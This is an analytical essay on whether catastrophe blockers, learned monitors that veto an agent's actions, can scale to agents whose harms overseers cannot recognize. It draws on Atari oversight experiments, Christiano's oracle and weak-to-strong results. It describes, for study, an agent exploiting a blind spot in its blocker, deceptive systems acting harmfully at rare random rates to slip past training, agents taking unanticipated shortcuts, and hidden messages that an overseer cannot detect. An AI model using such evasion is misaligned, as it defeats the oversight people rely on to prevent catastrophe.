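# Whether catastrophe blocking can scale to agents whose actions overseers cannot evaluate

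## What a catastrophe blocker does and what it asks of its overseer

A catastrophe blocker is a safety mechanism that checks each action an AI agent proposes before the action runs. It lets most actions through, including clumsy ones, and stops only those that would be catastrophic. The blocker relies on an overseer, which can be a person, team or system, to judge which actions those are. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, explained the idea by comparing it to the safety driver in a self-driving car under test, who watches the traffic and takes control when an accident looks imminent.

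A safety driver understands traffic about as well as anyone does, but AI systems may come to take actions whose consequences no person can follow. It is not obvious that a blocker would help against such actions. That depends on what the blocker gets from its overseer, which is easiest to see in a set of video-game experiments from 2017.

### The blocker as a function

The experiments use reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state *s* (the current screen of a game, say), picks an action *a*, and receives a reward *r*, a number that scores the result. Training shifts the agent's behavior toward maximizing the expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent with no model of its environment learns to avoid a disaster only by causing it, typically many times.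 A blocker lets the agent attempt a disastrous action but stops the action before it takes effect.

A blocker is a function that takes a state and a proposed action and returns whether to run the action or replace it. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, wrote it as Δ: S × A → {0, 1}, with 1 for the pairs to block, and illustrated it with a small grid on which the goal is worth +1 and each lava pit −200. When the agent tries to step into lava, the human blocks the move, tells the agent it is still where it was, and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent never falls in, and it becomes less likely to try again. The blocker doesn't need access to the agent's inner workings, so the same one can work with very different agents.

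A blocker can let a catastrophic action through, which is a miss, or block a safe one, which is a false alarm. A blocker that stopped everything would have no misses but would make the agent useless, so the number of misses means little without the number of false alarms. The blocker also needs a fallback action to replace the one it blocks, such as braking, doing nothing, or sending the agent back to choose again. A blocker is only as safe as its fallback, and a safe fallback may be hard to find in some situations, such as when a car is moving fast on an icy road.

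A blocker also needs a rule for actions that nobody can judge. A default-allow blocker lets an action run unless a person or system judges it catastrophic, while a default-deny blocker stops an action unless it is judged safe. The two rules give the same result when the judgment is firm and opposite results when it is missing. Monitors for software agents still have the same basic form in 2026. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor that returns "continue", "ask" or "stop" before each action executes. *ReplayRCA* (2026) instructs its AI supervisor that needless interventions count against it, as do mistakes it lets through.

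### Human Intervention RL

On a small grid, the human can store every forbidden pair of state and action in a table and stop overseeing once the table is complete. A video game has far too many states for that, so Abel and colleagues outlined a classifier that would learn from the human's decisions instead. In their own experiment, though, a short program that checked a speed limit took the human's place. Later the same year, in *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried the scheme with real people watching and called it Human Intervention RL (HIRL).

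"Trial without Error" defines catastrophic actions as those "that the human overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances", including at the start of training. An agent learning to drive may go too slowly, which is only a poor action, but it may never hit a pedestrian. The paper doesn't specify in advance which actions are catastrophic, so the overseer decides case by case by blocking them.

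A human first watches every frame as a new agent plays a game at reduced speed. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action *a* in state *s*, the human sends a safe action *a\** to the game instead and replaces the reward with a penalty *r\**. In Pong, for instance, the agent may propose "down" twice. The human allows the first move, sees that the second would take the paddle into a forbidden zone, and substitutes "up". The software records each pair (*s*, *a*) and whether the human blocked it.

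With the game paused, the researchers used those records to train a convolutional neural network (a type of network suited to images) to predict the human's decision from the screen and the proposed action. This network is a learned blocker, a classifier that imitates an overseer's blocking decisions. It gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1, and the blocker stops any action that scores above a threshold. Because one miss is so much worse than one false alarm, Saunders and colleagues recommended starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it only until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game.

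After that, the learned blocker replaces the human. It oversees the agent at full speed for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training and is never removed.

### What happened in three Atari games

The researchers chose an event in each of three Atari games to count as a catastrophe, since nothing that happens in these games is a real one. Two of the researchers, Saunders and Sastry, served as the overseers, and the human phase lasted 4.5 hours.

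| Game | Stipulated catastrophe | Fallback action | Result under the learned blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | Move up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The character loses a life on Level 1 | The agent chooses again | Deaths per frame down from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

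Agents with no oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Overseen agents caused none in Pong and Space Invaders, which is impressive by comparison, and they still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents that had contributed nothing to its training data, including one the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. It did have false alarms. *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a set of slides by Evans, one of the four researchers, shows the blocked agent ending with a slightly lower score than an agent free to go anywhere, because the blocker stops some safe moves.

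The experiments also tested penalties without blocking, using agents that lost reward for a catastrophic action but could still carry it out. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in an episode, so any episode with a catastrophe ended in a net loss of reward. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but the rate never settled at zero. In Pong, the evidence points to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned once it stops getting the relevant experience. An agent that has learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen no longer receives the penalties that taught it to do so.

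To check this, Saunders and colleagues counted how many catastrophes an agent under the blocker attempted per episode. The ordinary agent averaged 0.012. Removing the randomness from its choices raised the rate to 0.079, switching off further learning lowered it to 0.003, and doing both lowered it to zero. While learning continued, the probability that an agent that had already mastered the game would take a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. This is a good reason to keep the blocker running after the agent seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

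The results were worse in Road Runner. Deaths fell fiftyfold, from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but the target was zero. At the lower rate, an agent that plays for ten million frames still dies about a thousand times.

The agent could also score more points by dying at the right moment. In Road Runner, it controls a cartoon bird that collects points while a coyote chases it, and a well-timed death on Level 1 lets it replay part of that level, where points are easier to earn than on Level 2. Reinforcement learning agents are known to learn this "score exploit". The first version of the learned blocker prevented the usual form of it, and for a long time deaths were rare. After 16 million frames, the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote.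 That position looks unlike the rest of the game, and the blocker presumably scored it too low to trigger a block. The agent's random exploration had, in effect, searched for inputs on which the blocker failed, and the reward had reinforced the one it found.

The researchers then found mistakes in the labels for the 20,000 frames of training data. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the network, and the average death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Much of the failure therefore came from careless labeling. The rest is harder to dismiss, since the training data came from a beginner agent and the blocker had to work on an experienced one, whose actions and surroundings were different. Still, a human's judgment would have been adequate, because anyone watching the video could see that the coyote was about to catch the bird, but the classifier had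 not learned to reproduce that judgment well.

### The price of the labels

Even where the copy was good, it was expensive. Saunders and colleagues estimated the overseer's total time, *C*, as a product of three quantities:

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

Here t_human is the time a person needs to label one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic observation, and N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. For Pong, the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120. Their product is about 15,900 seconds, or a little over four hours.

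The overseers needed only 120 examples because keeping a paddle off the bottom of the screen is such a simple concept. The initial ρ of 166 is low because an untrained agent often enters the forbidden zone. As the agent learns to avoid the zone, the overseer has to watch longer to see each example. Once the Pong agent had learned this, after about 200,000 frames, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the overseers had started with an agent that already behaved that well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days of continuous watching, or well over a year of forty-hour weeks.

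Overseers also have to watch for longer when catastrophes lie deep inside an environment. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, agents of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach every ledge they could fall from, and the researchers estimated that watching them would take a year or more. The researchers had to intervene even in Space Invaders, where the agent began each episode on the left and soon learned to stay there, so it rarely passed under the other barriers. They started some episodes in the middle or on the right, which they estimated saved 70 hours of labeling.

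The learned blocker saves labor compared with a human who watches all of training. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018), a shorter version of the 2017 paper, reported that labeling some 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, while watching all 5 million frames of training would take 125 hours. (Since 5 million is 125 times 40,000, and each 40,000 took 4 hours, the printed figures imply 500 hours, unless the two frame counts use different units.) The blocker saves labor by either figure, but the 2017 paper concluded that the method as built would not scale to richer environments.

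These figures describe the agents and classifiers of 2017, and the formula shows how to reduce the human labor required. A classifier that learns from fewer examples lowers N_cat. An agent that seeks out catastrophes early, preferably in a simulator, lowers ρ. A system that calls the human only when the agent nears unfamiliar situations reduces the number of frames to label, provided that it never fails to call when it should. Robotics researchers have since tried to reduce human labor in similar ways. In *UniIntervene* (2026), a learned model does much of the deciding about when to intervene, though usually because a robot has stalled.

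### Labor, speed and recognition

Labor is the limit that the 2017 experiments measured. Two others hardly showed, because the researchers chose catastrophes that kept them out of sight.

One of these is speed. The overseer has to act before the action takes effect, and people need at least a tenth of a second even for an easy judgment. Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down, but a car on the road has to be overseen in real time. Speed is also not always enough, because some catastrophes become unavoidable well before they happen. All the catastrophes that Saunders and colleagues stipulated were "locally avoidable", meaning that a correction at the last moment still prevents them. In Pong, the paddle can always turn back just above the forbidden zone, but the decisive error behind a lost point may lie hundreds of frames earlier. Abel and colleagues had already pointed out that a slow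 car can brake just short of an obstacle, while a fast one has to brake much earlier. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders conceded that even safety drivers can find it difficult to notice a problem and intervene in time.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this with two versions of a task in which a puck must reach a target without entering a barrier. The puck can stop within one step in the first version but needs about a dozen to stop from full speed in the second, because its brakes are weaker. An adapted form of HIRL worked in the first version. It failed in the second and in three other tasks with simulated robots, although it still led to significantly fewer catastrophes than using no blocker. To fix this, they ran the agent's policy several steps ahead in a learned model of the environment, applied the learned blocker to each predicted step,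 and replaced the current action if any step looked catastrophic. This brought catastrophes in both puck tasks close to zero.

The overseers in that experiment labeled only contact with the obstacle, at about a tenth of a second per label, and the model did all the prediction. Evans suggested a simpler remedy for some cases, which is to block well before an action becomes dangerous and accept more false alarms. Engineering seems able to ease the speed limit either way, but both remedies still depend on a person who can recognize a crash.

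The overseer's remaining task is to recognize catastrophes. In the Atari experiments, the overseer only had to notice that a catastrophe was imminent and name an action that averted it, which took no skill at the games. This low requirement is much of the appeal of blocking. As Saunders said in the interview, in many situations checking that an action is safe is easier than working out the best one, and where that holds, an overseer can supervise an agent that plays far better than they do.

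A theorem by Abel and colleagues shows how a blocker's guarantee weakens as the overseer's knowledge gets worse. Suppose the overseer estimates the long-run value of every action with an error of at most β, and the blocker stops every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest in that state. The blocker then never stops the best action, because errors of β in each estimate can make that action look at most 2β worse than another. Any action it allows is at most 4β worse than the best. Up to 2β of that gap comes from the blocker's threshold, β from overrating the allowed action, and β from underrating the best one. Once 4β exceeds the loss in value from a catastrophe, the guarantee no longer rules one out.

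HIRL hides this problem by defining a catastrophic action as whatever the overseer deems unacceptable. Under that definition, an overseer can mislabel a frame through inattention but cannot be wrong about what counts as a catastrophe. For an agent that understands its actions better than the overseer does, catastrophe has to be defined by the harm itself, whatever anyone thinks of the action beforehand. A recognizable catastrophe is then an action that the overseer would judge catastrophic if shown it with the time and tools available. An unrecognizable catastrophe is one that the overseer would judge acceptable under the same conditions. Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* describes this second kind, in which a powerful system's catastrophic actions look inoffensive to a human judge.

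Overseers could recognize every catastrophe in the three Atari games, including the deaths in the corner of the Road Runner screen. A larger staff would ease the labor limit, and being able to pause the world would remove the speed limit. But neither would help if the overseer couldn't recognize an action as catastrophic. The overseer would still label it "safe", and a classifier trained to imitate the overseer would be trained on that label.

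## The argument that blockers fail when overseers cannot recognize catastrophes

A wrong label does no damage by itself. The agent has to propose the mislabeled action, and the blocker has to repeat the overseer's mistake and let it run. According to the argument against blocking, both will happen once agents are capable enough. The argument has five premises:

1. The blocker's notion of catastrophe comes only from the overseer's judgments.
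2. A blocker trained on those judgments shares the overseer's blind spots.
3. A sufficiently capable agent has unrecognizable catastrophes among its options.
4. Training pressure, intent or accident makes the agent choose them often enough to matter.
5. The blocker allows whatever it does not judge catastrophic.

It follows that, past some level of capability, the blocker no longer prevents catastrophe.

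Even an agent that very rarely proposes unrecognizable catastrophes may propose them often enough to matter, because a single catastrophe is too many. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of proposing one each time it acts, the chance that it proposes at least one over a million actions is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

Even if the argument holds, the blocker still stops catastrophes that overseers can recognize, which may be most of them. How capable an agent must be before the blocker fails also depends on the overseer, since a team with a month and a laboratory may be able to evaluate actions that one person with a minute cannot. If a human checks every action, there is no classifier to train and premise 2 does not apply, but the human still cannot recognize some catastrophes.

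### Christiano's catastrophe oracle

The argument comes from *Learning with catastrophes*, which Christiano wrote in May 2016, a year before the Atari experiments. In his model, an agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript τ of what the agent observed and did, and a reward *r* between 0 and 1. An oracle can determine whether any given transcript is catastrophic. Christiano's example of an oracle is a quality-assurance analyst who reads the transcript and reports whether it looks catastrophic.

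The developers can show hypothetical transcripts to the oracle, so training can begin before the agent's first real action. Once the agent is acting, they have no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure. Christiano therefore rates a training method by the probability that it ends in catastrophe and the reward the agent collects if it doesn't.

He also assumes that some policy (a rule for choosing actions) never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. He needs this because the agent is meant to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, and otherwise there might be no such policy.

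Christiano then describes an idealized procedure. Before each episode, the developers search every possible environment for one in which the agent produces a catastrophic transcript. They train the agent on that transcript with a reward of −1 and repeat until the search finds none. A competent learner eventually stops producing catastrophic transcripts, but the search takes exponential time. In practice, a second AI system trained to find environments in which the agent fails would have to replace the exhaustive search.

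This procedure trains the agent itself to avoid catastrophe instead of using a blocker, but it depends on the oracle just as a blocker depends on the overseer. Even with unlimited computing power, the search finds only transcripts that the oracle would label catastrophic. If all of an agent's catastrophic actions looked fine to the oracle, the first search would find nothing and the agent would be deployed unchanged.

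Christiano thought a human could be the oracle for weak AI systems, but that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human, "so this approach doesn't cut it". He wanted the oracle to be a team of humans and AI systems that was more competent than the system in training. The team would also need a solution to the informed oversight problem, which is roughly how an overseer can learn enough about an action to evaluate it. The essay states the objection in one sentence and doesn't defend it. The five premises are a reconstruction of what must hold for the objection to be true of blockers.

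### Catastrophic in outcome or foreseeably catastrophic

In a comment under the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that it is a strong assumption that a never-catastrophic policy exists. If the oracle judges only outcomes and the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, then for any outcome the oracle would condemn, some environment produces it regardless of the agent's actions. If an asteroid is on its way, for instance, every policy ends in catastrophe. For the assumption to hold, Christiano has to limit what the environment can do or have the oracle judge the agent's actions as well as their outcomes. Shah suspected that judging the actions would amount to asking whether they were "knowably going to cause something bad".

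Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that the essay already covers this, since it counts a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision on plausible observations. He added that an agent responsible for preventing every catastrophe would spend its effort foreseeing disasters and neglect its task. Shah answered that the essay should at least mention that the oracle must determine which catastrophes an agent is accountable for, and rmoehn agreed.

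The exchange doesn't specify who must be able to foresee a catastrophe for it to count as foreseeable. Suppose an agent proposes a change to the software that controls a power grid, and the change will bring the grid down next winter. If neither the agent nor the overseer could have worked this out, the action is catastrophic but not foreseeably so, and a blocker could stop it only by luck or by blocking many other actions too. If the agent could have worked it out but the overseer couldn't, the action is foreseeably catastrophic only when judged by what the agent could foresee.

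The overseer's standard is useless for the argument against blocking because, as used in Human Intervention RL, it rules out unrecognizable catastrophes by definition. The outcome standard is too broad, since it counts as blocker failures even disasters that no safety mechanism could have foreseen. The argument is strongest for actions that the agent could foresee would be catastrophic but that looked acceptable to the overseer, because the knowledge needed to prevent the harm existed and the blocker lacked it.

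### Eight recognizable catastrophes and two others

Suppose that an agent makes ten catastrophic proposals over some period, and that the overseer would recognize eight of them and judge the other two acceptable. A blocker's recall is the share of catastrophic actions it stops. If the blocker has learned the overseer's judgments, improving it has the following effect:

| Recall on the eight recognizable | Recognizable ones missed | Unrecognizable ones missed | Recall on all ten |
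|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 40% |
| 75% | 2 | 2 | 60% |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 80% |

Going from the top row to the bottom cuts the catastrophes from six to two, which is well worth the effort. But the two that the overseer cannot recognize get through in every row, and the developers won't see them in their test results. If the overseer also labels the test data, those two actions are labeled safe, and the blocker in the bottom row scores 100%.

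Collecting more labels helps with the eight recognizable catastrophes. If each labeler independently has a 10% chance of overlooking each one, a single labeler misses 0.8 of them on average. A majority vote of three labelers errs 2.8% of the time, missing 0.22 on average, and a vote of five errs less than 1% of the time. Every labeler votes "safe" on the other two catastrophes, so any majority does too. The extra votes make matters slightly worse, because these two wrong labels are now unanimous and look like the most reliable ones in the data.

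Li and Cai (2026) formalized this in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. They asked what a model that learns from several unreliable supervisors can find out about their errors without any correct labels. Disagreement among the supervisors shows how their errors differ, but not any error they share. Suppose three labelers score the danger of an action at 2, 3 and 4 out of 10. The true danger could be 3, with errors of −1, 0 and +1, or it could be 9, with errors of −7, −6 and −5. The scores are the same in both cases, so collecting more from the same people cannot distinguish them.

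Their remedy is to add correct labels, which they call anchors, and in their model a modest number can be enough. For a blocker, an anchor would be a correct label on a catastrophe that the overseer judges acceptable. The overseer cannot provide that label, but a labeler with different blind spots might. The developers would then have to let a single objection block an action, because a majority would outvote the one person who saw the danger. That rule would cause more false alarms than a majority vote.

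### When a student exceeds its labeler

There is good evidence that premise 2, that the blocker shares the overseer's blind spots, can fail, although it seems almost true by definition for a classifier trained to imitate the overseer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) found that strong language models trained on the labels of much weaker ones usually outperformed those weaker models.

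They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave the highest score the student could hope for. They measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

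The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0% for a student that only matches its teacher and 100% for one that does as well as if it had seen the correct answers. When a GPT-2-level model taught OpenAI's GPT-4, the PGR was typically about 50% on 22 language tasks. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers raised it to nearly 80%. On predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, the PGR was only about 10%.

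Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model already understands the task from its earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. Similarly, a blocker built on a strong model might learn from the overseer's labels to block proposals that are catastrophic, rather than proposals that look catastrophic to the overseer. It would then block all ten proposals, including the two that the overseer mislabeled.

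Other explanations have followed. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several, among them that the student has more capacity than the teacher and that training stops before the student has absorbed the teacher's mistakes. A result that *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) cites from earlier work relates the gain to how far the student departs from its labels:

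student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels, and ε is a leftover term. A student that reproduces the teacher's labels perfectly has no misfit, so the inequality does not guarantee any gain.

If a blocker recognized two catastrophic actions that its overseer had labeled safe, it would block them, and the developers would count two false alarms. If they asked the overseer to check, the overseer would again judge both actions safe. The developers would then naturally retrain the blocker or raise its threshold until it let the actions through. To get a blocker more accurate than its labels, they would have to leave some apparent false alarms uncorrected, without knowing which ones.

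Whether a student can correct its teacher's mistakes in these cases depends on the kind of mistake, as Burns and colleagues showed with answers to science questions. When they corrupted the labels at random, the student became far more accurate than its labels. When the teacher instead used a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, and it did little better than the teacher. When they added random noise to the labels of such a teacher, the student removed the noise but kept the teacher's mistakes, recovering roughly the teacher's original performance.

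The third version closely resembles the ten proposals. The student corrects random slips in labeling the eight and learns the systematic error about the other two. It learns that error better the easier the error is to predict, and a model trained on vast amounts of human writing can probably predict easily what people would find harmless. Burns and colleagues raised the same concern about their main results. Their larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than the smaller ones, which is encouraging, but those students had no practice at predicting small language models, while future systems will have had a great deal of practice at predicting people.

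The averages also don't show whether a student catches the catastrophic actions a blocker must stop. If ten of an agent's 10,000 actions are catastrophic, a student that misses the two that overseers cannot recognize and gets everything else right is 99.98% accurate. The PGR figures come from language tasks on which Burns and colleagues had roughly balanced the classes, unlike in this example.

One alternative is to train only on cases the overseer can judge and hope the training generalizes to harder ones. The same researchers tried this with chess puzzles. Models trained on easy puzzles did well on puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as without the training, or slightly worse. Overseers who can't identify and exclude the cases that are too hard for them are in a worse position still.

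Later tests that come closer to a blocker's conditions are discouraging. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods for getting correct judgments out of a language model with no labels, or with labels only on easier tasks. They made the data difficult in ways that real oversight data may well be too. In one test, on spotting malicious sequences of computer commands, 99% or all of the training examples were safe. In another, the data contained a feature that stood out more than truth did. For example, when they asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning instead. No method was reliable on any of the challenges. In a blocker's data, whether an action looks harmless to people could easily stand out more than whether it is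 harmless.

The highest score for weak-to-strong training so far should be read with similar caution. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents work on improving the methods. Two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after a week of tuning, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

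The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so the correct labels guided their search. That is a sensible way to do the research, but nobody could run the same search on catastrophes that overseers cannot recognize without already having the correct labels for them.

Premise 2 is therefore too strong as a general claim, since students sometimes correct their teachers' mistakes. It is most likely to hold for mistakes that are systematic and easy to predict, and an overseer's blind spots are probably both. With only the overseer's labels, a developer could not check whether the blocker had overcome those blind spots.

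### Chance, intent and selection

Even if the blocker has those blind spots, the agent may never propose an action that falls in one. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* claimed that AI systems cannot randomly stumble into catastrophic actions, because such actions are highly complex. If that is right, the possibility of accidents gives little support to premise 4.

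The claim depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The center gives destroying all life on Earth as an example and explicitly excludes a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, but Christiano's 2016 essay opens with a self-driving car that speeds through a residential area and hits a pedestrian. A car can do that by accident, and anyone watching could recognize it. Simple catastrophes are the easiest to cause by accident and usually the easiest to recognize, so blockers should do well against such accidents.

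The center's arithmetic shows why a complex catastrophe is unlikely to happen by chance. Suppose an action is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 specific ways at once, each with a probability of 1 in 100. If the 20 are independent, the probability that all of them occur together is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But they are far from independent when an agent chooses its actions for a purpose. If 1 plan in 100 requires all 20, the probability is about 1 in 100.

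One such purpose is to cause harm. The Alignment Research Center is mainly concerned with systems that behave well in training while intending harm later, which it expects to act catastrophically far more often than harmless systems do. Such a system doesn't have to know when training has ended. It can cause harm at random at a very low rate and rely on being used for much longer than it was trained. At one chance in a million per action, it would have about a 10% chance of giving itself away in 100,000 training actions and would almost certainly act within ten million actions afterwards. Ziegler described the same strategy in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, and warned that training with a poor oversight signal may produce a system that can fool whatever oversight there is.

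The center distinguishes blocking catastrophic actions from its own purpose, which is to estimate how likely a system is to act catastrophically and so to tell a deceptive system from a harmless one. A detector with even a small chance of recognizing each catastrophic action may be enough for that estimate. A blocker needs a much higher chance, because if it recognizes a given kind of catastrophe 1% of the time, the first attempt gets through 99 times in 100. If the detector has no chance at all and the agent knows it, the estimate fails too, because the deceptive system looks as safe as the harmless one.

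The agent doesn't need to intend harm either. Training selects for actions that earn reward, and some of those may be catastrophic for reasons the reward doesn't measure. If ten of an agent's million possible plans are unrecognizable catastrophes, an agent choosing at random picks one of the ten once in 100,000 choices. But if one of them earns the most reward, a good optimizer picks it every time. A blocker can make this worse during training, because it removes high-reward plans that look catastrophic and leaves the agent to find high-reward plans that look fine. The Road Runner agent found a gap in its blocker this way, although a human could still see what was wrong.

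In a more recent example, Wen and colleagues had agents train a strong model with the help of a weak teacher. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the model choose that answer. On coding, an agent ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. The researchers had tried to remove such shortcuts from the data beforehand but still met ones they hadn't anticipated. They caught these and disqualified the results. The study is therefore good evidence that optimization finds options its designers overlooked, but not that the designers couldn't recognize those options once they saw them.

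The possibility that an agent causes a catastrophe by honest mistake is harder to dismiss than the possibility that it stumbles into one at random. Around 1930, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants that would neither burn nor poison people. Scientists didn't work out until the 1970s that these chemicals destroy the ozone layer. The chemists had searched deliberately for something useful, and the harm came from a property they weren't checking. An AI agent that invents chemicals or rewrites infrastructure could make the same sort of mistake, and an overseer who knew less than the agent would have little chance of correcting it.

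Premise 4 therefore still holds despite the center's objection, because selection and honest error can produce a catastrophe without an agent assembling one by chance. The experiments so far don't show how often they would produce one that the overseer also fails to recognize.

### Which premise each reply attacks

Premise 5 doesn't hold for a default-deny blocker, which blocks any action that nobody has shown to be safe. This helps only if the overseer can distinguish knowing that an action is safe from seeing nothing wrong with it. Giving the overseer AI assistance targets premise 3, since better tools should leave the agent with fewer catastrophic actions that the overseer can't recognize.

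Three other replies challenge premise 1 by giving the blocker a basis for its decision other than the overseer's verdict on the action. Developers could try to read what the agent expects the action to do. They could train a separate predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm. Or they could specify forbidden states in advance and have a program check each action against that specification.

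None of these replies changes premise 4. To make an agent less likely to choose catastrophic actions, developers would have to change how they train it.

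## What makes an action's consequences impossible to judge

Premise 3 holds that a sufficiently capable agent can take catastrophic actions that its overseer cannot recognize as catastrophic. How serious this is depends on why the overseer fails to recognize them. More staff or a better-designed blocker would eliminate some of the reasons, but at least one would remain.

### Size, ignorance, delay and omission

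Some actions are too large to read. Suppose an agent proposes to change 400,000 lines of a bank's software, and a careful reviewer checks 400 lines an hour. The review would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work, even if every line is easy to understand. Fifty reviewers could finish in half a week, but they might miss faults that appear only when two distant parts are read together. The Atari experiments faced a similar labor limit, which more money can largely solve.

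An overseer may also understand what an action is without knowing what it will cause. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) mentions an agent that exercises stock options, which creates a tax liability. The button looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the tax rule. A tax adviser would solve this problem, but advisers help only when some human knows the relevant facts. When chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons, nobody knew that they would damage the ozone layer.

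Harm can also build up over many steps that each look fine. Suppose an agent manages a hospital's emergency drug stock and proposes 20 times to cut the remaining stock by 5%. Each cut looks like a sensible saving, but together they leave only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the original stock. A blocker that evaluates each cut separately allows all 20. One that records the original level and compares the remaining stock with it catches the pattern early, but someone still has to think of tracking the right quantity. Delay makes this harder, because an overseer can't learn from mistakes until they show, which may take years.

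Omissions pose a different problem because a blocker checks proposed actions, and an agent that leaves out a necessary step has proposed nothing wrong. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added a "Remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. The feature passed its tests, but the agent never wrote the check that makes the server reject expired sessions, so an expired login could still work.

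A blocker can handle some omissions by treating "finish" as an action and refusing it while a necessary step is missing. The overseer then has to think of the missing step, which is harder than judging a proposed one. The method also works only for tasks that end. If an agent running a water plant fails to close a valve, it proposes nothing at that moment for the blocker to refuse.

### The informed oversight problem

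In all these cases, a more capable overseer is better at judging an action's consequences. But an agent that deliberately hides information can prevent even an overseer smarter than itself from judging them. Christiano posed this as the informed oversight problem in 2016.

The version in jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, has two parties. Agent A chooses an action *y*, and overseer B gives it a score B(*y*), which A tries to maximize. U(*y*) is how good the action really is by B's own standards. B wants scores that lead A to do its best at U. For that, B(*y*) must be an "efficient" estimate of U(*y*) relative to A, which means that A cannot predict the direction in which B is wrong about any action. If E_A stands for what A expects given everything it knows, the condition is:

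E_A[U(*y*)] = B(*y*) for every action *y*

When this holds, the action with the highest score is also the one A expects to be best. When it fails, A may know that B overrates some action, and can then raise its score by choosing that action over a better one.

Greater general ability does not guarantee that B meets the condition. In the problem as jessicat states it, a strong B oversees a weak A, and B can still fail because A may think of things while choosing *y* that B never thinks of. The overseer therefore has to know what the agent knows about this particular action.

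An overseer that only blocks catastrophes doesn't have to rank the acceptable actions, so it can be badly wrong about how good they are. It only needs to assign a high probability of catastrophe to every action to which the agent would assign one. This weaker requirement doesn't help when the agent has hidden the harm, because the overseer then assigns a low probability to exactly the actions to which the agent assigns a high one.

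### Proofs that an action is safe and proofs that it is dangerous

Two of jessicat's examples look alike but have opposite consequences for a blocker. In one, A solves a large Sudoku puzzle but fills in only part of the grid. The entries are good if they fit some complete solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but it has many solutions, and most of the ones B finds don't match A's entries, so B can't tell whether the entries are good. A can easily fix this by showing B the full grid, which B can check quickly.

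In the other example, B wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. B can't distinguish a picture with a message from one without, so it has to give both the same score. Anyone who knows how to extract a message can prove that it is there, but A can't prove that a clean picture has none. Similarly, a copy of the original book proves that an author plagiarized a story, but no document proves that a story is original.

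A one-way function O, such as SHA-256, makes the difference in effort precise because it is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose B wants strings that are not equal to O(111*x*) for any short *x*. An honest agent picks a string at random, while a dishonest one picks a short *x* and outputs O(111*x*), which takes a single computation and looks just as random. If B knows that *x* is 60 bits long, it has 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) candidates to try, which takes more than 36 years at a billion per second. Each further bit doubles B's work and adds almost nothing to A's.

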